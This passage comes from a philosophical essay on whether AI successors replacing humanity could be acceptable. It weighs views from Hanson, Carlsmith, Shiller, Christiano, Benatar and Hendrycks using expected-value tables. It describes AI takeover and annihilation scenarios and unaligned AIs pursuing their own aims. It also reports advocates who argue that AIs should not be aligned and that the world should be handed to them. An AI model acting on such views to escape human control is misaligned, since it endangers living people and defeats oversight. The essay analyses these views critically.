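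Critics have mostly argued either that AI successors would differ from our descendants in more than kind, or that preferring our own kind is not a bias.

### Descent through culture

Hanson thinks AIs would be our descendants too. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. On this view, a girl who learns to haggle and tell jokes from her neighbours inherits these habits from them, much as she inherits her eye colour from her parents. People are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a regard for liberty, and Hanson expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they help build.

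Some readers took this for a metaphor, but Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* replies that he meant it literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing caused and that shares its tendencies. By this definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, though friction soon stops them. A computer virus you release also counts, as does a novel you write that leads other people to write similar ones.

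Hanson accepts all this, but he thinks some descendants are more worth indulging than others. He favors those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these criteria. But in AI takeover and AI annihilation the machines kill every child alive, so they do about as badly as possible on the criterion of harm to our other descendants.

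One reader pointed out that even if Hanson's definition is sound, it doesn't explain why anyone should care about descendants of this kind. A schoolteacher's thousand pupils might together carry far more of her habits into the future than her only son will, but she doesn't love him less for that.

People would also have unequal shares in these descendants. AI systems learn largely from text, so a novelist in London has probably contributed more to them than a herder whose language nobody writes down. Another reader asked Hanson how people would feel if a single family from a different culture became the ancestors of everyone on Earth. Most people would probably feel that their line had ended, even though the species continued, and the herder might feel the same about a civilisation of machines.

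Hanson is right that AIs trained on human culture would not be complete strangers. That gives people some reason to prefer them over aliens as successors, but it does not show that they would be as good as grandchildren.

### What natural selection favours

Hanson also argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Advanced AIs don't exist yet, so for now he counts them as descendants rather than rivals. He therefore thinks people who want to fight them because they are strange are making a "huge evolutionary mistake".

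He compares such people to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. He says that before anyone lives in space, it makes no evolutionary sense to favour one kind of descendant over the other. But a danger can be worth avoiding before it exists. A couple who somehow knew that their next child would murder the two they already had would have an excellent reason not to conceive it.

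Natural selection is also a poor guide to what anyone should want. It would favour a man who spent all his spare time donating to sperm banks, but he would not be making a mistake if he preferred to play the cello.

Selection may not even give a single answer. A reader of Hanson's blog imagined animals that raise infants adopted at random from the whole population. Genes for this habit would not spread, because the adopters use their resources on unrelated young. But the habit might spread as culture if the young learn it from their adopters. Hanson favors the cultural answer because he thinks culture now dominates human evolution. That may help him predict what will spread, but it gives nobody a reason to be glad when it does.

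Perhaps he needs evolution only to explain away the fear of AI. But a parent's love for a child also has an evolutionary explanation, and that doesn't make it less reasonable. Enthusiasm for AI successors is just as easy to explain away. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, suggests that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people will be receptive to ideologies that make replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. Such explanations may be true, but they don't show whether the fear or the enthusiasm is justified.

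### Fear of future strangers

Hanson argues more convincingly that our human descendants may be just as alien to us as AIs would be. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours with or without AI, and some of us may live to meet them.

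According to the philosopher Carlsmith in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people who worry about AI fear future machines more than future humans because they think machines are more likely both to kill everyone and to have values that would make the future worthless. On his reading, Hanson denies both claims and therefore attributes the extra fear to partiality towards one's own group, or "othering" the AIs.

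On whether AIs would kill humans, Hanson expects developers to design AIs to fit into roles that humans now fill, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because a system can do a human job without having human values, and the law may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. He adds that fear of those who are different isn't always prejudice, since people are right to fear a man who likes murder. This is the most urgent part of the dispute for people alive today, because their lives depend on who is right.

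One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by arguing that AIs may not band together. Clever people could in principle combine against everyone else, but they have no common cause, and the same might be true of AIs. Another reader replied that this assumes many AIs are reliably on our side, and that without them the result could look much the same to us whether or not the other AIs were united.

Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about human values, and that over time our descendants will come to care only about things as empty to us as paperclips. Even then, he argues, a machine civilisation with empty values would be no better, and we would have a reason to influence the values of future humans as well. Carlsmith thinks we can sometimes do this without brainwashing anyone. For example, suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who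 would care only about paperclips, and somebody diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who would believe in moral duties. That person has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created beings devoted to causing suffering, they too would be glad we had not changed their values. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they did not make us more like them. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could convince him that it is wrong, and then he would agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake.

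This defence is not open to Hanson, because he thinks reason has had little to do with how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by our world however well they understood it, and we might be horrified by our descendants' world. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly notes that earlier humans do not endorse later drift in values. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value. But if human values are going to drift somewhere terrible, that is a reason to worry about humans too, rather than to worry less about AI.

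One of Barnett's critics doubts that AIs and children are equally likely to drift from our values. He argues that shared genes and culture pass values to the next generation much more reliably than AI training is likely to. A toddler, for example, complains when her brother gets more cake long before anyone has explained fairness to her. Barnett replies that he means the AIs that will actually exist, which human data and training methods will shape, not arbitrary ones. Neither offers much evidence. Even if an AI has read more about fairness than any child, it may not care about fairness.

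### Loyalty to one's own kind

People might prefer grandchildren to AI successors even if the AIs were just as gentle and shared as many of our values. Critics call this preference speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of it in 2015 because Musk opposed letting digital minds take over.

Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to the one she has for her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she does not expect strangers to prefer her family to their own. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build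 a worthy successor, but she would not choose extinction on the grounds that the successor would be better than humans.

Panickssery says biology hardwired this preference in her. One commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that a biological origin alone doesn't justify an instinct. But most people approve of loving their families after thinking it over, and that love doesn't require hurting anyone. It becomes objectionable when it does harm, as when a minister gives a public job to an unqualified nephew.

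Williams defends a similar loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that favouring humans requires only that they matter more to us. Critics of speciesism often suppose that it requires thinking humans matter more to the universe, but Williams replies that the universe has no point of view. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

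Williams also sees a difference between this attitude and racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely relied on race alone, but made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. He concedes that this does not rule out that the attitude is a prejudice.

Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams and discusses his best-known example, in which aliens who are wiser and better than us decide that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams thinks people who reject the human prejudice would find it hard to justify resisting. He compares resistance to a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to dominate or assimilate it. He thinks the question that would remain is "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011)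 quotes in applying the example to malevolent aliens.

Choosing a side does not make the choice right, since loyalty to an ethnic group can keep a language alive or lead to a massacre, as Williams knew. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, objects that the real question is which group loyalties are acceptable. Barnett makes a similar point by suggesting that readers replace "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments about AI and see whether those arguments still sound fair.

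A preference for human over machine successors differs from a preference for one's own culture in whom it affects. An American who wanted only North American values to survive would be slighting billions of living people. A couple who would rather have grandchildren than machine successors slight nobody, as long as no conscious machines exist. On Narveson's view, a being we never create has no complaint. This defence has limits, because a government that paid only white couples to have children would be racist even if the children it failed to encourage were never born. But that policy would insult living people, and there may be no conscious AIs to insult. If there were, loyalty to humans would not justify treating them however we liked.

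The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends only on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He argues that we probably wouldn't be very bothered to discover that half the human population is made of silicon, and concludes that species does not matter. Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which has little to do with genetics, and that the silicon people would still count as human in that sense.

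This answers Savulescu well, but it also supports Hanson's position. If someone can be human in the sense that matters without human DNA, then machines that grew up among us and shared our lives might one day count as human too. Williams's loyalty would then be a reason to ask whether they had become some of us, rather than a permanent reason to reject them.

Barnett cares much more about the people alive today than about the human species and all its potential descendants. If a coalition is to include future beings, he thinks joining with AIs is more practical, because they will probably be more powerful. His loyalty to living people fits a present-only standpoint very well. But surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that many living people want humanity to continue, and someone loyal to them has to give that wish some weight.

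### One per cent a generation

Panickssery accepts a very gradual improvement that ends with beings unlike us, in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She compares this to our evolution from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

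Gradual change can still lead a long way from its starting point. If each generation keeps a share r of its parents' values, the share of ours that remains after n generations is

rⁿ.

| Each generation keeps | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

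If each generation keeps 99 per cent of its parents' values, every parent can truthfully say that their children share nearly all of their values. Yet at 25 years a generation, only 37 per cent of the original values remain after 100 generations (2,500 years), and less than 1 per cent after 500 (12,500 years). An AI that shared only 37 per cent of our values would seem very alien if someone built it next year, but it would share as much of our values as our descendants in the 100th generation would.

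The calculation is crude because nobody can count values like coins, and a lost value may return. Some values may also be very hard to lose. If a share c stays fixed and only the rest drifts, what remains is

c + (1 − c) × rⁿ.

With c at 40 per cent and r at 99 per cent, about 40 per cent of our values would remain after 500 generations. Love for one's children and dislike of pain may belong to this stable core. One of Hanson's readers argues that the cultures our biological descendants invent will stay within the range that minds with human emotions can produce, while machines have no such limit by default. Hanson answers that the human range is already terrifying enough. He also expects genetic engineering to allow further changes, which could shrink the core.

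People who prefer human successors because they expect them to share more of our values face another difficulty. Some forecasters think AI systems will be able to design successors that share their values perfectly. Suppose the first AIs had 80 per cent of our values and never lost any, while each human generation kept 99 per cent of the previous one's values, with no core that stayed fixed. By the 23rd generation, less than 600 years from now, the machines would share more of our values than our human descendants would. Someone who cared only about how much successors shared our values might then prefer the machines in the long run. But humans would be closer to us for the first few centuries, when most of the descendants whom living people can imagine caring about would live.

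The speed of change also matters to living people. If culture changed fifty times as fast as it does now, 2,500 years' worth of change would take 50 years. By the age of eighty, a woman who is thirty today could see changes that would otherwise have reached only her remote descendants.

### What a gradual path adds

Even if Gradual change and Peaceful succession end in civilisations equally alien to us, a person might have reason to prefer Gradual change because of how its civilisation comes about.

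Panickssery thinks it matters that each generation endorses the next, but this doesn't mean the first would endorse the last. A woman might approve of her daughter's values, and the daughter of her own daughter's, while the woman herself would be appalled by the values of the tenth generation. A commenter on Panickssery's post describes a similar change within his own life. He says his 2010 self would have been horrified by the person he was in 2025, and he resisted some of the changes for months, but by 2025 he fully approved of them. His later approval doesn't settle whether the changes were good, just as our satisfaction with our values doesn't settle what the Greeks should have wanted.

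Requiring each generation to endorse the next ensures that none has to hand the world to successors it rejects. But much of human history would fail a strict version of this condition, since parents have often disliked what their children believed. A weaker version requires only that parents be glad, on the whole, to have their children as successors, and most families probably meet it. People could also endorse AI successors, but in Peaceful succession they would have to judge a much larger change within a lifetime or two, with no earlier case to learn from.

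A gradual path also gives people time with those who come after them. A woman who has a daughter at thirty and lives to eighty shares fifty years with her. If the daughter also has a child at thirty, the woman shares twenty years with her grandchild. She therefore knows the people who take over from her, though not their remote descendants. This weakens the comparison with AI, since people may accept the passing of their own generation partly because they know and love the next one.

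Panickssery says she values every organism along the way, not just the one at the end. She might accept a simulation in which her family and their descendants lived through the whole process at enormous speed and the last of them emerged to repopulate the world, but only if the intermediate people lived fully real lives. Skipping straight to the final generation would leave out most of what she cares about.

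In Peaceful succession, the last humans would also overlap with their successors, but these humans would have no grandchildren. Someone who wanted grandchildren would have a reason to prefer Gradual change even if they didn't care what the world looked like 12,500 years later. That reason is an attachment to particular people, not a bias in favour of human DNA. But if everybody truly preferred living with machines to having children, nobody would have this complaint, and Barnett's comparison is strongest in that case.

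Gradual change also gives people more chances to correct mistakes. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before later generations abolished it. People's control over gradual change is easy to exaggerate, because nobody chose the transition from foraging to farming or the states and social hierarchies that followed. But as long as there are further generations, somebody can try to correct earlier mistakes.

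Peaceful succession would narrow those chances. For about fifty years after the last birth, some women could still change their minds and have children. After that, restarting humanity would require artificial wombs or similar technology. If the AIs copied their values perfectly, any fault in the original values might last for ever. If they copied them imperfectly, the values could drift as ours do, perhaps without a shared human nature to limit how far.

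None of this rules out machines as the eventual successors. People might alter their bodies and minds a little in each generation, or gradually move into computers, with parents approving each step and anyone free to stop. Panickssery is unsure whether she would support editing herself gene by gene into a distant descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on and endorse every step. If humanity became a civilisation of machines this way over a hundred generations, it would be a case of Gradual change, much closer to the passing of generations than a handover within one lifetime would be.

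## Whether the welfare of successors can make up for the loss of humanity

Someone who would rather have grandchildren than machine successors might still hesitate if the machines would be much happier. The machines might never age, fall ill or worry about money. Several writers have argued that such lives could justify the end of humanity, or at least make it less bad.

### Shiller's case for replacement

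Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should make way for such creatures on purpose:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without human faults such as cruelty and ageing.
3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
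4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans.
5. So once such creatures are possible, we should arrange for humanity to die out and devote the resources to them.

Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their successors for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, not that anyone has a duty to take part or that governments should stop people having children. His argument supports Peaceful succession but gives no support to AI takeover. In a footnote he adds that replacing all the animals on Earth as well would be about as plausible, because wild animals suffer so much.

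The argument depends mostly on its premise about future generations. Shiller defends this premise by starting from a claim most people accept, that we should not do great damage to future generations for a small gain. Suppose a country burns coal for a century and in doing so changes who is born. The people who suffer from the heat would not otherwise have existed, so the policy has not made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem. If the country still acts wrongly, the reason must be that it chose a future with less well-being than it could have had. A country that refuses to make the future much better at little sacrifice does the same. Shiller also points out that nearly every large policy helps some later people and harms others. If only the harms counted, we could not justify most large projects, such as building a railway.

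A critic can accept the point about railways and still deny that anybody has to create happy machines. Benefits might offset harms without giving anyone a reason to act, just as a high wage can make a dangerous job acceptable without obliging anybody to take it. On this view, burning the coal would still be wrong and building the railway would be permissible.

Shiller answers three other objections. The first is that hardship gives human lives their depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures exactly as much hardship as was good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given us the right amount. The second is that it would be better to cure humanity's faults than to replace humanity. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would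 need farmland and houses. The third is that humans are valuable because they add variety to the world. He replies that artificial minds could vary far more than ours do, and that a few small communities of humans could remain.

Anyone who offers to keep those communities concedes a good deal, because humanity has not gone extinct if a few thousand people remain. The dispute is then about how much of the planet humans should keep.

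The loss to people alive today may also not be small. If Scheffler is right about how much we rely on having human successors, we could lose the equivalent of tens of billions of good years. Shiller could reply that this is still small compared with a utopia that lasts forever.

He suggests that a sceptic might deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, argue that something in us is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He calls the last view extreme and says few people hold it. Yet anyone who judges only by the interests of people now alive already holds something like it, and so does not accept the premise his argument starts from.

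### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) start from nearly the opposite view, that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve humanity. They would turn to artificial successors only if a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, made extinction hard to avoid.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can study her sick daughter closely enough to replace her if she dies. Robots might likewise take on the memories, manners and affections of particular people. Factories probably couldn't make billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm decide, perhaps after a vote to rely on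 it. They consider favouring artists, or old people who have been through a lot, for the richness of their experience. This is an odd reason to choose them, because Lavazza and Vilaça expect that the copies would probably not be conscious.

They argue that even unconscious successors would preserve part of what is valuable in the world. The robots could treat one another well and add to human knowledge. They might restart life from simple chemicals and guide evolution until conscious beings appeared again.

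Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the proposal as an insurance policy and raises two worries about it. One is that it accepts extinction too soon, because the money and talent used to build successors could be used to prevent the disaster instead. This is a particular problem if the disaster is a rogue superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop it if enough of them were ready. But as Erler replies, a network strong enough to protect the successors from a rogue AI should also be strong enough to protect the humans. He grants that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case.

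Erler also worries that the policy may achieve nothing of value. Some philosophers think that a person survives as long as enough of their memories, beliefs and desires carry on. If these don't require consciousness, a person could in theory survive as a machine that feels nothing, and might go on gaining knowledge and completing projects. Erler doubts that many people would want this. He compares it to living extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if those years produced a great novel, when nobody would ever consciously read it. He has similar doubts about a world where machines like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make great advances in every field but nobody is conscious of them.

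The welfare of successors could matter to people alive today in the way a life insurance payout matters to a policyholder, who will be dead by then but cares about whoever will receive it. Life insurance is a poor purchase if nobody will collect, and Erler concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. He also distinguishes "malignant" extinction, in which everyone dies, from "benign" extinction, in which the people who made up humanity live on as members of a new species. Only benign extinction would benefit those people themselves.

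### Good successors and deserving ones

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should be glad to see an unaligned AI in charge. An unaligned AI pursues its own aims instead of trying to do what the people it works for want. Christiano was thinking mainly about what an AI would do with the rest of the universe, and set aside what would happen to people on Earth.

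He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than that. He guessed that unaligned AIs, by achieving their own goals, would recover about a quarter of the value people lost by failing to align them, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. If a quarter is right, a typical unaligned AI would fall far short of his standard.

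Christiano warns against confusing the claim that an AI deserves kindness with the claim that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. A conscious AI that suffers deserves our help, but it might still fill the galaxies with something worthless. People who compare AIs to children tend to overlook this, and he thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo that spread through space pursuing profit, or a garbled version of it, might have no moral value.

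He nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and illustrates this with a scheme that he admits is implausible. People would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet but get another from a civilisation that had simulated it, and all of them would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. To keep out cheats, each would first test whether its simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others. The drawback for people alive today is that they would certainly give up their planet, but would get one in return only if they were already living in somebody else's simulation.

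Christiano still prefers to build aligned AI, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later, whereas a handover may be irreversible.

### Counting future AIs but not future humans

If only those alive today count, the happiness of AIs that have not been built yet cannot offset anyone's death. If those future AIs do count, so do the humans who would otherwise have lived. It is therefore inconsistent to say of an AI takeover, "We were all going to die anyway, and at least they will be happy," because this counts the AIs who do not exist yet but leaves out the humans who do not exist yet.

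The earlier figures show how much the slip matters. In that example, the 8 billion people now alive have a lifetime well-being of 50 each, or 30 if AI systems kill them next year, and 100 billion humans or AIs follow them, also at 50 each. The table gives totals in billions.

| Who counts | Ordinary human future | Childless ending | Peaceful succession | AI takeover | AI annihilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
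| People alive now | 400 | 400 | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| People alive now and future AIs | 400 | 400 | 5,400 | 5,240 | 240 |
| Everyone, human or AI | 5,400 | 400 | 5,400 | 5,240 | 240 |

Under the rule in the middle row, a machine civilisation that murdered eight billion people is thirteen times as good as an ordinary human future. Hardly anyone would defend that rule openly, but people adopt it whenever they console themselves for the end of humanity with the joys of its successors and forget the grandchildren. (Barnett and Hanson do not make this mistake, because they compare future AIs with future humans.)

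Counting everyone removes the inconsistency but gives people alive today little protection. Total well-being is then only 160 lower after an AI takeover than in an ordinary human future. If each AI had a well-being of 52 instead of 50, the total would be higher after the takeover. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a reason against killing that does not depend on totals, such as the complaint each victim could make under contractualism.

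### Three ways round the test

AIs with interests might already exist. If they do, there is no good reason to leave them out, and "people alive now" should become "everyone who exists now". This change would include only existing AIs, not the billions that might follow them. Suppose 10 million conscious AIs existed today. Each would have to gain 16,000 units of well-being, or 320 times the well-being of a good human life, to balance the 160 billion units that people now alive would lose in an AI takeover.

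Copying complicates this, because a copy could be seen either as a new being, which doesn't count until it exists, or as a continuation of the original. If copies are continuations, the happiness of a billion later copies could belong to a single AI running today, and most of the future would count after all. It seems better to treat copies as separate beings once their lives diverge, as we treat identical twins.

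A company could also change who counts from the present-only standpoint by building conscious AIs. If it built 100 billion of them next year, anyone who took that standpoint the year after would have to include them. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that once people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger humanity. That conflict is easiest to avoid before anyone builds such AIs.

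Another way around the test is to appeal to what living people want. A woman with no children might hope that someone will be happy after she is gone. Her hope counts under the reasons version of the present-only standpoint because it belongs to someone alive today. But its weight depends on how much she cares, and 200 billion happy successors would hardly please her twice as much as 100 billion. Peaceful succession would also satisfy her hope without killing anyone, so her hope does not support AI takeover unless takeover is the only way to have successors. Even then, few people would want their hope fulfilled if it meant that they and everyone else would die.

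The remaining option is to extend Narveson's uneven treatment of happiness and misery to machines. Someone who does this can ignore the happiness of future AIs and still object to their misery without contradiction, so the welfare of successors could make an outcome worse but never better.

### An expected-value comparison

Readers who do count future beings, human and artificial, need to know how likely the successors are to be conscious and how their welfare would compare with ours. Let p be the probability that they are conscious, and let r be the total welfare they would have if they were, divided by the total welfare of the humans who would otherwise have lived. If unconscious machines have no welfare, Peaceful succession has higher expected welfare than an ordinary human future when

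p × r > 1.

For AI takeover, the successors must also make up for the lives cut short, which on the figures above raises the threshold to 1.032. (If someone counted future AIs but not future humans, the threshold would be only 0.032. A 4 per cent chance that equally happy machines were conscious would then be enough to justify killing everyone.)

The ratio r combines the number of successors with how well each one lives.

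| AIs per future human | Welfare of each AI compared with a human | r | Probability of consciousness at which the two futures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | Twice as high | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | The same | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | Twice as high | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | One tenth as high | 100 | 1% |

The answer depends mostly on the number of successors. The probability that they are conscious cannot exceed 1, but a computer might run thousands of minds on the energy one person uses, and nobody knows the limit. Someone who put the chance of machine consciousness at one in a million would still have to prefer replacement if r were two million. Many people will distrust the method because it lets a wild guess about numbers override everything else they believe.

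The chance that the successors suffer matters nearly as much. Suppose the AIs have a 50 per cent chance of being conscious (p) and, if conscious and living good lives, would have three times humanity's welfare (r). Replacement then scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 1 for humanity. But if there is a one-in-five chance that conscious AIs would instead have lives as bad as the good lives are good, the score falls to 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.9, which is below humanity's.

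Estimates of p are also easy to get wrong. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people think unaligned AIs would have little value because they picture a stereotypical paperclip maximiser. This is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but the evidence for optimism is weak too. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test that looks for signs of consciousness in how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. They admit that advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training had restricted them, and the text used to train these models includes a great deal about reincarnation.

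Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* notes that chatbots which claim to be conscious may win more attention and help from users, while companies often instruct their chatbots to deny being conscious. An AI's statements about its own experience are therefore poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

If people could find out whether the machines were conscious, it would be better to wait. With p at 50 per cent and r at 3, immediate replacement is worth 1.5. Waiting for a reliable answer, and then replacing humanity only if the machines are conscious, is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, minus any value lost through the delay. This calculation illustrates Christiano's case for keeping the choice open.

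Keeping some humans would also reduce expected welfare only slightly. If humans kept a tenth of the resources and produced a tenth of the welfare they would have had, the expected total would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45 instead of 1.5. The world would then still contain experience if the machines turned out to feel nothing. The calculation can support building a great many AIs, but it gives only a slight reason to get rid of the last humans.

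### Pleasures that nobody misses

A pessimist can reject the whole comparison. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar defends an asymmetry between pleasure and pain:

- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Nobody grieves for the happy Martians who don't exist, but it seems good that there are no tortured ones. The same asymmetry would apply to an AI that somebody might build. If the AI exists, its pains are bad and its pleasures are good. If it never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad. Benatar therefore thinks that never existing is better in one respect and worse in none. If he is right, human extinction without successors is better than replacement by any beings who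 can suffer, however happy they are most of the time.

One objection to Benatar is that a pleasure is still better than nothing, even if its absence is not bad. He answers by comparing someone who often falls ill but recovers quickly with someone who never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for the first person but gives him no real advantage over the second. This comparison may not help Benatar, because quick recovery is good only as a remedy for illness, while falling in love or hearing a great concert seems good in itself. If pleasures like these count in favour of a life, a wonderful life with one headache in it is worth starting.

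Shiller cites Benatar for evidence of how badly human lives go, but argues for creating successors with better lives, whereas Benatar opposes creating any new lives. Benatar would object to Shiller's proposal to give successors whatever hardship makes a life go best, because he would see it as creating avoidable suffering.

His asymmetry does allow for machine successors that could feel pleasure but never pain. Existing would not harm them, though there would be no reason to create them for their own sake. The unconscious successors that worry Erler would be ideal on this view, and a pessimist would welcome a p of zero, because they could care for the last humans and complete our work in physics with no risk of suffering.

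### Who wants succession now

Some people in the AI industry now openly advocate succession. In May 2026 Sigal Samuel of Vox published *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a report from a symposium held by Daniel Faggella, who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity. The people she describes believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. They conclude that it is wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world to them even if we go extinct. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape US government AI policy.

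Samuel says the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are curious about it, but attending doesn't mean they agree with it, and Samuel herself was there. She could quote only the keynote speakers by name, so it is hard to tell how many of the others were convinced. In a podcast for Vox, she discussed how much the movement borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics".

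Faggella, whom Kulveit quotes, expects a successor that stands "above man as man is above rodents". Its interests might then count for more than ours once it existed, but until it exists it has no interests for us to neglect. The comparison may also worry people alive today, since such a successor might treat them as people treat rodents.

According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, though the machines might displace us from existence. But something inevitable can still be worth resisting, as when people see doctors about the effects of old age. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, appeals to physics and claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. A forest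 fire turns energy into entropy very quickly, which suggests that this process is a bad measure of value.

Kulveit's account of why such ideas spread applies especially to people who build AI. They know the arguments that AI is dangerous, yet they are making it more powerful and want to think well of themselves. It is also sad to expect that machines will surpass everything one is good at. Believing that the successor deserves to inherit the world relieves both the conflict and the sadness. One commenter fairly objected that somebody could write nearly the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain why opponents hold a view before answering it.

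Kulveit's three direct arguments against succession are more useful. The first is that humans are far from the limits of their wisdom, so they could improve themselves before deciding about successors. The second is that advocates tend to defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get will be good. The third is that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. This last argument applies even if the successors' lives would be superb.

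### Hendrycks's case against replacement

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to explain why happy strangers should not displace us. Hendrycks asks readers to imagine that the mayor of Chicago could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that can feel intense bliss. If only total well-being matters, the mayor should sell. Hendrycks thinks this would be a betrayal, because the mayor's job is to look after the community that already exists.

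In his theory, an individual or a community is a pattern of memories, relationships, values and projects. It should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, with each person or AI weighted by how much of the pattern they carry:

S = the sum of c × w.

Here w is someone's well-being and c is how connected they are to the pattern, from 0 to 1. When several individuals carry the same piece of the pattern, such as a language, they divide the credit for it equally. This is close to the reasons version of the present-only standpoint, because whose well-being matters, and how much, depends on an existing pattern.

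Hendrycks applies the formula to a choice between a billion flourishing humans and a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human has a well-being of 50 and each AI has a well-being of 1, the AIs have 2,000 times as much well-being in total. But in Hendrycks's simplified version of the formula, where the pieces of the pattern are independent, each piece contributes its share of the pattern multiplied by the average well-being of those who carry it. The humans carry the whole pattern, so they score 50. If the AIs carry only 30 per cent of it, such as the English language and basic logic, they score 0.3.

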